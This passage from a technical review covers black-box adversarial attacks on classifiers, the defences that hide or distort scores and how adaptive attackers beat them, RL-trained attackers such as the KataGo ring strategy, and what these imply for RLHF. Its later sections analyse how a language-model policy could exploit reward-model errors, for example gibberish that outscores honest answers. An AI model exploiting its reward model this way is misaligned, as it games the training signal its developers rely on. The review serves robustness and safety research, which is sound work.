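|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per value | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Per value | Bandit, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Per value | Bandit, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| Euclidean length | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Euclidean length | Bandit, time prior | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Euclidean length | Bandit, both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

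The paper's conclusion claims a two- to sixfold improvement in success rate and query efficiency. The table supports the lower part of that range. On the images that NES could solve, both priors together reduced the number of queries by a factor of 2.5 or 2.9, depending on the budget, and failures by a factor of 4.8 or 2.2.

The improvement didn't always carry over to other networks. On VGG16 with a Euclidean budget, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%. The settings were tuned for Inception-v3 and left unchanged, so better settings might have fixed this. The improvement, a factor of about three, is also small next to the factor of 268,203 in the worst-case theory. Most of the gap between theory and practice must come from the attack's tolerance for poor estimates, since NES already needed few queries without either prior.

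*Prior Convictions* found that the gradients of 5,000 images were not concentrated in a few large entries, whether it described them by pixels, by wavelets (small localized waves) or by principal components (the patterns that account for most of the variation). This is evidence against the idea that the attacks need few queries because only a few pixels matter. If the gradients were concentrated, an attacker could use compressed sensing, which recovers a signal with few large entries from a small number of measurements.

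### Smooth patterns and surrogate models

SimBA's low-frequency wave patterns work for much the same reason as the tile prior. A smooth pattern changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so if their derivatives have the same sign, the effects add up instead of cancelling. This explains why wave patterns produced useful score changes more often than single-pixel directions did. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also mention earlier attacks that reduced the number of unknowns with principal components, random groups of pixels, or an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images).

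A surrogate model, another network trained on a similar task, can supply directions specific to the image. The attacker computes the surrogate's input gradient without querying the target and uses it as a first guess. If the cosine between this guess and the target network's gradient is *c*, the guess is as accurate as an estimate from about *c²d* random directions. On a 299-by-299 image, a guess with a cosine of only 0.1 would be as accurate as an estimate from about 2,700.

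The advantage depends on how similar the two networks are. In the surrogate experiment described earlier, it was about as large as the advantage from wave patterns. For language models, the closest equivalent may be a policy and a reward model that share their pretraining.

### Effective dimension

A formula for the progress of a single step makes precise the earlier argument by Salimans and colleagues that difficulty depends on how many directions affect the outcome. Near its current point, a smooth function is roughly quadratic. Write *g* for its gradient, *H* for the matrix that describes how the function curves in each direction, and *L* for the largest curvature. Suppose the optimizer measures the slope along one random Gaussian direction *u* and takes a step of size *h*. On average, this reduces the function by

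*h |g|² − ½ h² ( |g|² tr(H) + 2 gᵀHg )*

where *tr(H)* is the sum of the curvatures. The first term is the progress, and the second is the cost of also moving in directions where the function curves upward. With the best step size, the optimizer makes at least *L / (tr(H) + 2L)* times the progress that a standard gradient step guarantees. The slowdown is therefore at most

*tr(H)/L + 2*

If the function curves equally in all *n* directions, this comes to *n + 2*, close to the factor in the worst-case theory. But if it curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in all the others, the slowdown is at most 102, even with a billion variables. The ratio *tr(H)/L* is one way to define the effective dimension.

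A low effective dimension could explain why zeroth-order methods can fine-tune language models. MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a two-point finite difference to all the weights of a pretrained model at once, which saves the memory that backpropagation would need. If the slowdown compared with gradient descent were close to the number of weights, often billions, fine-tuning this way would be impractically slow. Malladi and colleagues attribute MeZO's success to a low effective dimension. They argue that a pretrained model's loss curves strongly in relatively few directions.

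Qiu and colleagues later tested their averaged baseline and query reuse on memory-efficient fine-tuning of language models, among other tasks, and report faster convergence than with other zeroth-order methods. This confirms that fine-tuning from loss values alone is practical, but it is only indirect evidence about the effective dimension, because a method can work even if the proposed explanation for it is wrong.

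A low effective dimension helps less in an image attack than in training. Moving the weights in a flat direction does no harm, but a perturbation budget counts every change to the image, including changes that don't affect the score. For images, the more important reason few queries are enough is that a white-box attack has far more effect than it needs, so a black-box attack can succeed with a fraction of that effect.

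### What query lower bounds leave open

A lower bound says how many queries any algorithm must make, however clever it is. Duchi and colleagues prove one that matches the performance of their own method up to a constant factor. They consider noisy linear functions with an average squared gradient length of at most *G²*, inside a ball of radius *R*. After *k* pairs of function values, even the best algorithm has an expected error, on the hardest of these functions, of at least

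*(GR / 24) · min( √(d/k), 1 )*

The guarantee doesn't improve until the number of query pairs exceeds the number of variables. A classifier can be easier to attack than the hardest function the guarantee covers, because its gradients have structure that the algorithm can exploit. Most classifiers also return the same scores every time they receive the same image, whereas the guarantee assumes that each new pair comes from a new random example. The bound concerns the distance from the best possible value, so an attack could still cross a decision boundary much earlier.

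The same paper shows that an optimizer needs fewer queries when it can evaluate two points on the same example. The hardest convex problems then take on the order of *d/ε²* evaluations, compared with *d²/ε²* when the optimizer gets only one noisy value per example. Comparing the two values removes the variation between examples. GRPO gets a similar benefit from comparing the scores of several responses to the same prompt, which cancels out differences in how high the reward model scores each prompt.

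Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a bound for recovering the signs alone. Suppose every query consists of a complete guess at the *n* signs, and the answer is exactly how many are wrong. There are *n + 1* possible answers, so each carries at most *log₂(n + 1)* bits of information, while the signs contain *n* bits. Recovering all of them therefore takes at least

*n / log₂(n + 1)*

queries. For 268,203 values, this is about 14,900, more than the median for a whole NES attack.

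The attack stays within the bound because it never recovers all the signs. Getting 51% of them right requires only about 77 bits, for which the same counting argument gives a minimum of five queries. Random directions need about 170 slope measurements to do this in the linear model, so the bound doesn't rule out more efficient methods. The bound also doesn't apply exactly to real attacks, because a classifier returns a score instead of a count of wrong signs. The score can contain more or less information than the count, depending on its precision and how smoothly it changes with the image.

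## Whether hiding or distorting the scores protects a model

An attack on a classifier can fail because the attacker has no useful gradient, because the returned scores are misleading, or because the network makes few mistakes within the perturbation budget. The network is robust only in the last case. In the other two, adversarial inputs still exist, and a different attack may find them.

### Gradient masking

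Suppose a developer rounds a classifier's scores so that the winning class always gets 1 and the others get 0. The input gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a simple white-box attack fails. But every picture gets the same label as before, so all the adversarial inputs remain. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network has no gradients useful to an attacker but may still have adversarial inputs.

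Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, which arose in three ways:

- **Non-differentiable steps.** The defence processes the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the operation normally but, when computing the gradient, replaces it with a similar differentiable function.
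- **Randomness.** The defence changes the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient from one run is wrong for the next. The attacker averages gradients over many runs.
- **Very long computations.** The defence processes the image in many rounds, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the rounds.

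These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Those six, tested on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, kept 0% to 9% accuracy. Without an attack, the standard networks in the same study were 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 78% accurate on ImageNet. The seventh defence, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy.

Those attackers had the network's weights. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) also tried attacks that used only scores, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Their method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), is almost the same as NES with mirrored pairs, but each entry of the random direction is +1 or −1 instead of a Gaussian number.

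Like NES, SPSA can follow a slope that the gradient at a single point misses. The table compares each defence's accuracy under the original type of test with its accuracy under a stronger attack.

| Defence | Images | Original style of test | Stronger attack | Type of stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classifying | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend, which adjusts the image to make it more likely under a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
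| A network that removes adversarial noise | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | White-box |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | White-box, averaged over the randomness |

According to the paper's abstract, gradient-free attacks broke several defences, but SPSA accounts for only two of these rows, and JPEG compression was already weak. PixelDefend is the best evidence that an attack using only scores can succeed when the gradient is masked. The noise-removing network had won a competition against more than 100 attackers who didn't know which defence they faced, but an ordinary white-box attack on the complete system reduced its accuracy to zero.

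Uesato and colleagues also tested a defence that resembles a KL penalty. They used a generative model to flag images with low likelihood, setting the threshold so that 1% of real images were wrongly flagged. The defence caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial images, but none when the attacker optimized for both a wrong label and a high likelihood. Those images were more likely under the model than the real ones. This shows that adversarial inputs can exist among outputs to which a generative model assigns high likelihood. The attack used gradients, so it doesn't show that a score-only optimizer would find such inputs.

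Discrete tokens block the reward model's gradient in RLHF much as JPEG compression blocks the classifier's gradient here. The results above suggest that we can infer very little from such a block about whether adversarial inputs exist or whether an optimizer can find them.

### Distorted scores

A score-based attacker compares scores, so a service can mislead the attacker by changing them. The simplest way is to add random noise. If the noise is larger than the differences the attacker needs to measure, many comparisons come out wrong. Other defences rescale the scores or change how the reported scores depend on the true ones. The table gives the success rates of untargeted versions of Square Attack, a random search. The last column gives the most successful of the attacks that researchers adapted to each defence.

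| Defence | Network and images | Query limit | No defence | With defence | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100% | 43.1% | 75.7% |
| AAA-sine | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100% | 45.8% | 81.4% |
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

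In Random Logit Scaling, Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random positive number *m*, choosing a new one for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order but changes how far apart their probabilities are. For example, if there are only two classes and the logit for "apple" is 1 higher than the logit for "dog", their probabilities are 73% and 27%. With *m* = 0.5 they become 62% and 38%, and with *m* = 10 "apple" gets more than 99.99%.

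An unusually small *m* can make an image look much closer to misclassification than it is. Square Attack then keeps that image and may reject better ones later because their reported scores look worse. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, random scaling reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5%. The successful attacks took only 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence, which suggests that the attack usually succeeded almost immediately or got stuck. Adding noise to the image reduced the success rate only to 75.5% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while random scaling did not lower accuracy. But when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 instead of 0.05, the attack succeeded 86.9% of the time despite the scaling.

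An attacker can also average the scores from several queries of the same image. On CIFAR-10, averaging 10 queries gave a success rate of 42.5%, and averaging 25 gave 75.7%. The two tests used different samples of images, so the exact difference isn't reliable.

An attacker may be able to get around the defence more easily by dividing the logits by their overall size, which cancels the multiplier they all share. If the service returns the scaled logits, as the paper assumes, this would take no extra queries.

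Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, changes the curve that relates the reported lead of the correct class to its true lead. In the linear version, the reported lead usually rises when the true lead falls, so an attacker who follows the scores goes the wrong way. The attacker can defeat this by going in the opposite direction. The sine version reverses the slope only in some places. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it by switching direction whenever ten attempts in a row brought no progress. This raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average successful attack took 2,946 queries instead of 115.

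**Dashed Line Defense.** Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, designed a curve that should mislead the attacker in both directions. They divide the range of possible leads into intervals of length *τ*. For a true lead that lies a distance *r* above the bottom *b* of its interval, the reported lead is one of these:

*high branch: b + hτ + (1 − h) r*

*low branch: b + hτ − h r*

The defence switches between the branches many times within each interval. With the paper's settings of *τ* = 6 and *h* = 0.3, a true lead of 2.1 falls on the low branch, and the service reports 1.17. If the attacker reduces the true lead to 1.0, the image lands on the high branch and the service reports 2.5, so the lead appears to have grown when it actually shrank.

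Switching direction raised the success rate against this defence only from 27.7% to 28.1%. The best tactic that Fu and colleagues tried was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an apparent setback, but less often as the attack goes on. It succeeded 39.1% of the time against the defence and only 41.9% of the time on the undefended network, so it is a weak attack even without the defence. The paper describes the result as an equilibrium in which both sides play their best strategies, but testing only four attack tactics is not enough to support that claim.

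The paper also proves a limit on how often attacks can beat a randomized version of the defence. The limit applies to attackers who always keep the image with the lower reported lead, even if they have unlimited queries. If the true lead starts at *τ* or more and no step changes it by more than a tenth of *τ*, such an attack succeeds with a probability of at most 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. Square Attack succeeded far more often than this in the experiments, so real attacks must often take larger steps or start from smaller leads.

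*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that uses the network's gradients to find probabilities that keep the same top label but lead an attacker as far as possible from the useful direction. This distorts the scores more than the other defences do. On ImageNet, it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling.

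The tests against adaptive attackers are not very informative. Averaging ten queries lowered the attack's success rate from 33.8% to 24.0%, and switching direction lowered it to 30.1%. The defence always returns the same output for the same image, so averaging only uses up queries.

The paper's explanation for the defence's success also seems incomplete. On ten ImageNet images, the misleading direction was often about 50 degrees from the true one. An attacker taking very small steps would then misjudge about 28% of random directions (50/180), and following the misleading direction would still give 64% as much progress as following the true one. The NES estimates described earlier were much further off and still worked, although their errors were random instead of systematic. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't prove what caused the lower success rates. Sudden changes in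 the reported scores from one image to the next may also have contributed.

All of these defences can keep the top label unchanged, so they do little or nothing against a label-only attack. Dashtbani and colleagues consider this weakness less serious because label-only attacks need many more queries, but RayS, described earlier, typically needs only a few hundred. Distorting the scores therefore makes some attacks harder but doesn't remove any of the network's errors.

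### What gradient access is worth on a robust model

Adversarial training does remove errors, because the developer keeps generating adversarial images and teaches the network to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this method masks gradients. An adversarially trained network is therefore well suited to comparing attacks with and without gradient access, since its gradients are useful to a white-box attacker.

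Uesato and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255. A white-box attack reduced the network's accuracy to 47%, and SPSA reduced it to 51%. SPSA succeeded where the white-box attack failed on only 0.2% of the images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap on a stronger network, whose accuracy was 61.1% under a white-box attack and 64.9% under SPSA. The two attacks also reached similar loss values on most images.

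In both experiments, attacks that used the gradient reduced accuracy by only about four percentage points more than attacks that didn't. The network misclassified 53% of the images under the first white-box attack and 49% under SPSA. Both figures include images that it misclassified without any attack, so the ratio of SPSA's successes to the white-box attack's was somewhat lower than 49 to 53.

The difference in the number of queries was much larger. In the 2019 experiment, SPSA ran for up to 40 steps, with 8,192 random directions per step. At two queries per direction, that is up to about 655,000 queries per image, although the attack stopped early if it succeeded. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps in their white-box attacks. Gradient access therefore saved a great many queries but made only a few more images vulnerable. Both kinds of attack have improved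 since, so the gap may be different now.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. The diffusion-model attack described earlier, which had no pixel limit, fooled adversarially trained networks about as easily as the others. Developers can train reward models on adversarial responses too, but a policy doesn't have to keep its responses close to any original.

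### Distorting a reward

A classification service can distort its scores because many users need only the label. In RLHF, the score is what the policy learns from, so the training algorithm normally receives it undistorted. A developer could add noise, but this would give little protection. If the noise *n* has an average of zero and doesn't depend on the response, then

*E[ (s(y) + n) ∇log π(y) ] = E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ]*

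The expected policy gradient is the same as before. Each estimate is noisier, but training averages over a large number of responses anyway, much as an attacker averages repeated queries. A random positive multiplier with the same average for every response would only rescale the expected gradient. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes both results approximate.)

A curve like AAA's would do more to mislead the policy, but it would also reward worse responses more than better ones when the reward model is right. Clipping the reward at a maximum is less harmful. It could stop a policy from pursuing an error that gives gibberish an enormous score, because raising the score past the limit would not increase the reward. But gibberish that reaches the limit would still get the same reward as the best honest answer.

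## Reinforcement learning used as the attack on classifiers and game-playing networks

In some attacks, researchers train a policy and reward it for making a fixed network fail. They have done this with images, sentences, simulated robots and the board game Go.

### Learning a distribution of adversarial images

An NES attacker moves a single image until the classifier gets it wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, instead trained a probability distribution over altered versions of an image, so that a sample from it would probably fool the classifier. The attacker minimizes

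*J(θ) = E[ f(x′) ]*

where *x′* is an altered image drawn from the distribution and *θ* stands for the distribution's parameters. The loss *f* is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class, and it stops at zero once a wrong class is ahead. Apart from the sign, *J* is the same kind of average that a policy gradient raises.

The distribution starts as a Gaussian with a fixed width and a centre that the attacker adjusts. At each step, the attacker draws 300 noise patterns around the centre, turns each into a valid image within the perturbation budget, and queries the classifier. The attacker then standardizes the losses with GRPO's advantage formula and moves the centre toward the patterns with the lowest losses. The standard limit was 600 steps, or 180,000 queries per image.

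Li and colleagues attacked 13 defended networks. They fooled six of them on every image and another five on more than 90% of images. The table compares some of these success rates with those of the NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues and the white-box methods of Athalye and colleagues.

| Defence | Images | White-box | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
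| Adversarial training plus thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of on-off digits | CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 100% | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Pixel deflection, which moves some pixels and then smooths the image | ImageNet | 97.0% | 8.5% | 100% |

NATTACK did at least as well as the white-box methods on 10 of the 12 defences that faced both, but this probably overstates its strength. On two of those networks, even the older ZOO attack beat the white-box methods, which suggests that the white-box methods were poorly suited to those defences. Li and colleagues also retuned NATTACK's settings for images that resisted the standard ones. Gradient access still saved a lot of time on ImageNet, where the white-box attack took about 4 seconds per image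 and NATTACK took about 71.

Most of the NES attack's improvement on the network with thermometer encoding came from fairly small changes. Clipping every sample to the budget before querying it, instead of clipping the image after each step, raised the success rate from 42.3% to 54.7%. Searching in a transformed space where every point gives valid pixel values raised it to 83.3%, and standardizing the losses raised it to 90.9%.

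### Replacing words in a sentence

An attacker can try to fool a text classifier by replacing some of the words in a sentence. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses REINFORCE to choose the replacements. The policy consists of the probability of replacing each word and the probability of choosing each substitute for it. At the start, every word is equally likely to be replaced, and every substitute for a given word is equally likely to be chosen.

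The attacker samples up to a quarter of the words in a sentence, replaces them one at a time, and queries the classifier after each replacement. The reward is how far the correct label's probability has fallen from its value for the original sentence. If the label hasn't changed after the last replacement, REINFORCE updates the sampling probabilities and the attacker samples again.

The policy took an average of 81 queries to attack ALBERT, a language model trained here to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. A particle swarm, a search method in which many candidates move toward the best ones found so far, took 178 with the same substitutes. On a classifier of news articles, the policy averaged 78 queries and a genetic algorithm 640. The policy's advantage was much smaller in a comparison with greedy search on ALBERT, at 93 queries against 101. Zang and colleagues also report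 that the policy had a higher success rate than all these methods, and human judges found that its altered sentences kept their original label about as often as those from the other methods.

These results suggest that a policy gradient is not a much weaker search method than specialized algorithms, at least on a small problem. The policy only chose among prepared substitutes for a few words, whereas a language model chooses every token of its response from its whole vocabulary.

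The score-based policy starts afresh on each sentence, although the paper presents the method as learning from past attacks. Only the label-only version carries anything over. The attacker first trains it on a different classifier whose scores are available, then gives it a reward of −1 for each failed replacement on the real target.

### One agent for many images

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy to attack any image from a dataset. At each step, the policy receives the current image, its correct label and the classifier's scores. It picks five pixel values and changes each by at most 0.05. The reward is the drop in the log-probability of the correct label.

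Each step uses one query, and the attack keeps the change to the image only if the correct label's probability falls. The main version limits the total change to a Euclidean length of 0.3. Domico and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 1,200 updates, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in one experiment and 13,016 house-number photos from the SVHN dataset in another.

During training, the success rate rose by an average of 8.7% to 13.2%, depending on the network, and the number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. These gains are modest. The trained policy fooled VGG-16 on about 60% of images, so the untrained one must already have succeeded on roughly half. The attack keeps only the changes that help, so even random choices produce a search much like SimBA.

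The policy did about as well on images it hadn't trained on. The table compares it with Square Attack on those images, under the same limit on the total change. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Images | Classifier | Policy: success | Policy: queries | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 59% | 315 | 53% | 335 |
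| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 64% | 259 | 61% | 350 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 28% | 332 | 31% | 344 |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 45% | 285 | 48% | 263 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 60% | 255 | 48% | 273 |
| SVHN | ViT-B/16 | 32% | 344 | 29% | 262 |

Averaged over the six rows, the policy succeeded 48% of the time and Square Attack 45%. The claim of 17% more success in the paper's abstract comes from a second version of the policy, which penalizes the size of the change instead of limiting it. On the SVHN images where this version did best, its changes averaged 0.42 in length, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack. When both attacks had the same limit, the policy's largest advantage was 12 percentage points.

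### Spreading the cost of training

A trained policy changes how to count queries. Suppose training takes *T* queries, and the attacker then uses the policy on *N* inputs at *q* queries each. The average cost per input is

*T/N + q*

This falls toward *q* as the attacker uses the policy on more inputs. If an attack that starts afresh on each input needs *q₀* queries per input, training saves queries overall once *N* exceeds *T / (q₀ − q)*, provided that *q* is smaller than *q₀*.

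Domico and colleagues don't report *T*. If each update used 2,048 queries, the default in the software they used, training would have taken about 2.5 million queries. The largest saving in the table is 91 queries per successful attack, for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. At that rate, the policy would need about 27,000 successful attacks to save as many queries as training used. On two of the six rows, it would never break even. The true break-even point could come earlier, because many of the attacks made during training also succeed.

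NATTACK can reuse earlier attacks with less effort. Li and colleagues trained a second network on successful attacks to predict a good starting centre for a new image's distribution. This cut the time per ImageNet image from 71 to 48 seconds, but the attacker still had to learn a separate distribution for each image. According to *Adversarial Agents*, the attack in *Robustness With Query Efficient Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also treats each image separately, so using reinforcement learning doesn't by itself let an attacker reuse work across images.

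For a language model trained against a reward model, *q* is zero. After training, the language model can use any trick it has learned on a new prompt without querying the reward model.

### Opponents trained to beat one player

In a game, an attacker can influence what the other player sees only by making moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this is enough to fool a trained network. The tests used two-player games between simulated robots, such as one in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The players they attacked, called victims, had already trained against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

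Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and used PPO to train a new opponent against it. The opponent received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It could observe the victim's movements but had no access to the victim's weights or internal activity. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

In the runner game, the new opponent won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It fell to the ground in a contorted position without ever standing up, and the runner then failed to reach the line.

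To check that the opponent's appearance caused this, the experimenters hid its position from the runner, which then won 99% of games against it. Hiding the normal blocker's position made the runner do worse. Unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The policy had used only the results of games to find particular positions that the runner handled badly.

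This is good evidence that a standard policy-gradient method can find a network's errors from sparse rewards. But nothing in the training discouraged strange behaviour, as a KL penalty would. The results were weaker in a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses at once. The opponent learned to kneel, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the opponent won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. A rule that limits odd behaviour can therefore make errors harder to exploit, though this one didn't protect every victim.

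### Beating KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search examines possible continuations before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Training the opponent took 14.0% as much computing as training KataGo. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of 50 games.

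The opponent plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so these positions are adversarial inputs.

The errors also occur in a broad range of positions. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. This would hardly be possible if the attack depended on one exact sequence of moves.

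The Go attackers had more access than a policy trained on scores has. They couldn't see KataGo's weights or gradients, but they could run its network on any position and get its move probabilities, which their tree search used to predict KataGo's replies. They trained their own network much as KataGo was trained, to imitate the moves their search rated highly and to predict who would win, rather than with a policy gradient. The result shows that gradient access isn't necessary, but not that a single score per game would have been enough.

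An untrained opponent would lose almost every game against the full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues started training against early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the opponent improved. The opponent's network could also learn from lost games by predicting details such as which player would control each point on the board.

### Later defences in Go

The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. They then added a rule to KataGo against early passing, and that opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They found the ring strategy by repeating the attack against this defended version.

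KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions trained on these positions. They also tested their own defence, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's.

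| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched by the victim per move | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | New attacker that gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

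The new attackers started from earlier ones, so these shares may understate the compute an attack from scratch would need. The defences gave some protection. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat the attacker it had just trained against, and attackers generally won less often when KataGo searched more. But most of the successful new attacks used another version of the ring. KataGo's training on one version didn't reliably carry over to the next, even though people find the versions about equally easy to defend against.

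Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, with a vision transformer. The new version still lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may rarely encounter the positions it misjudges.

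## What differs when a language model is trained against a reward model

Text can't change in tiny steps as a pixel can, and the training algorithm gets information only about responses the policy has written. These and several other differences affect how easily training can find a reward model's errors, with some helping the optimizer and others hindering it.

### Rare responses

Suppose the reward model gives an absurdly high score to one particular response, which the policy writes once in a million attempts. The chance that a batch of 512 responses contains it is

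*1 − (1 − 0.000001)^512 ≈ 0.0005*

On average, the policy would need almost 2,000 batches to produce the response once. A higher score wouldn't make that happen sooner, because the score can't affect training until the reward model has returned it. The response contributes to the average update in the policy-gradient formula, but almost no actual batch contains it.

GRPO also limits the effect of a single high-scoring response. However far it scores above the rest of its group, its advantage is at most *√(G − 1)*, where *G* is the group size, or about 2.6 in a group of eight. A score of 50 can therefore have almost the same effect as a score of 5 million.

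These differences make the optimizer's task harder than an NES attacker's, who learns something from almost every query. A policy can reach a response it rarely writes only through other responses that it already writes fairly often and that score better than average.

For example, the response might be rare because it combines six odd features, each of which appears independently in a tenth of responses. A batch of 512 then contains about 51 examples of each feature, and if each one raises the score a little by itself, training can make all six more common at the same time. Once each feature appears in half of the responses, about eight responses per batch have all six. But if the score rises only when all six are present, responses with one or two of them score no higher, and training can't reinforce the combination until the policy samples a one-in-a-million response that has all six.

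Training can change a policy a lot when the intermediate steps increase the reward. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems. Over 460 steps, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 50%, and its median response length grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. Responses that long were probably uncommon at the start.

A policy may also need little search to find a reward model's errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that 9 of 800 scrambled responses outscored good reference answers before the attack policy had any training. At that rate, a batch of 512 would contain about six such responses.

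Developers' choices also affect how widely the policy explores. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes an extra phase of training on examples of agents at work, which the developers added to give reinforcement learning more to explore. During reinforcement learning, they adjusted the limits on each update whenever the policy's outputs became too uniform or too varied. More variety helps a policy find both better solutions and errors in the scoring.

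A lower sampling temperature has the opposite effect, because it makes unlikely tokens less common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of two reasoning models, reports that DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the stage that used reward models, because higher values led to incoherent text. If a token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at temperature 1 and the only alternative is nearly certain, lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes that token almost 20 times rarer. A response that needs several such tokens becomes rarer by that factor for each one.

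### The KL penalty compared with a pixel budget

A pixel budget of 0.05 is a hard limit that every image must meet. A KL penalty instead charges the policy for moving away from its starting model. With *π₀* for the starting policy, training maximizes

*E[ s(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)*

where *KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )* and *β* sets the price. Combining the two terms gives

*−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) ] )*

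Apart from a constant, this is *−β* times the KL divergence between *π* and a new distribution, which we get by rescaling the expression in square brackets so that it sums to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

*π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z*

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

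Under this formula, a high score can offset a response's rarity in the starting policy. Suppose that honest summaries of the landlord quarrel make up nearly all of the starting policy's output and score 2, while one gibberish summary scores 5 and starts at one in a million. The two become equally common when the difference in score equals *β* times the logarithm of a million, or 13.8*β*. The difference here is 3, so this happens at *β* = 0.22. If *β* is 0.5, the best policy produces the gibberish only about once in 2,500 responses. If *β* is 0.1, it produces the gibberish almost every time.

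The penalty is much more effective against long random strings. If the starting policy gives each token in a 100-token string a probability of 1 in 50,000, the string would need a score about 108 points higher to make up for its rarity, even with *β* at 0.1. Simplicia, the optimist in the dialogue described earlier, is right about outputs like these.

But the formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. The algorithm can reinforce the gibberish only after the policy generates it, so *π\** overstates what a limited number of samples can find.

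### Why a KL limit still allows odd text

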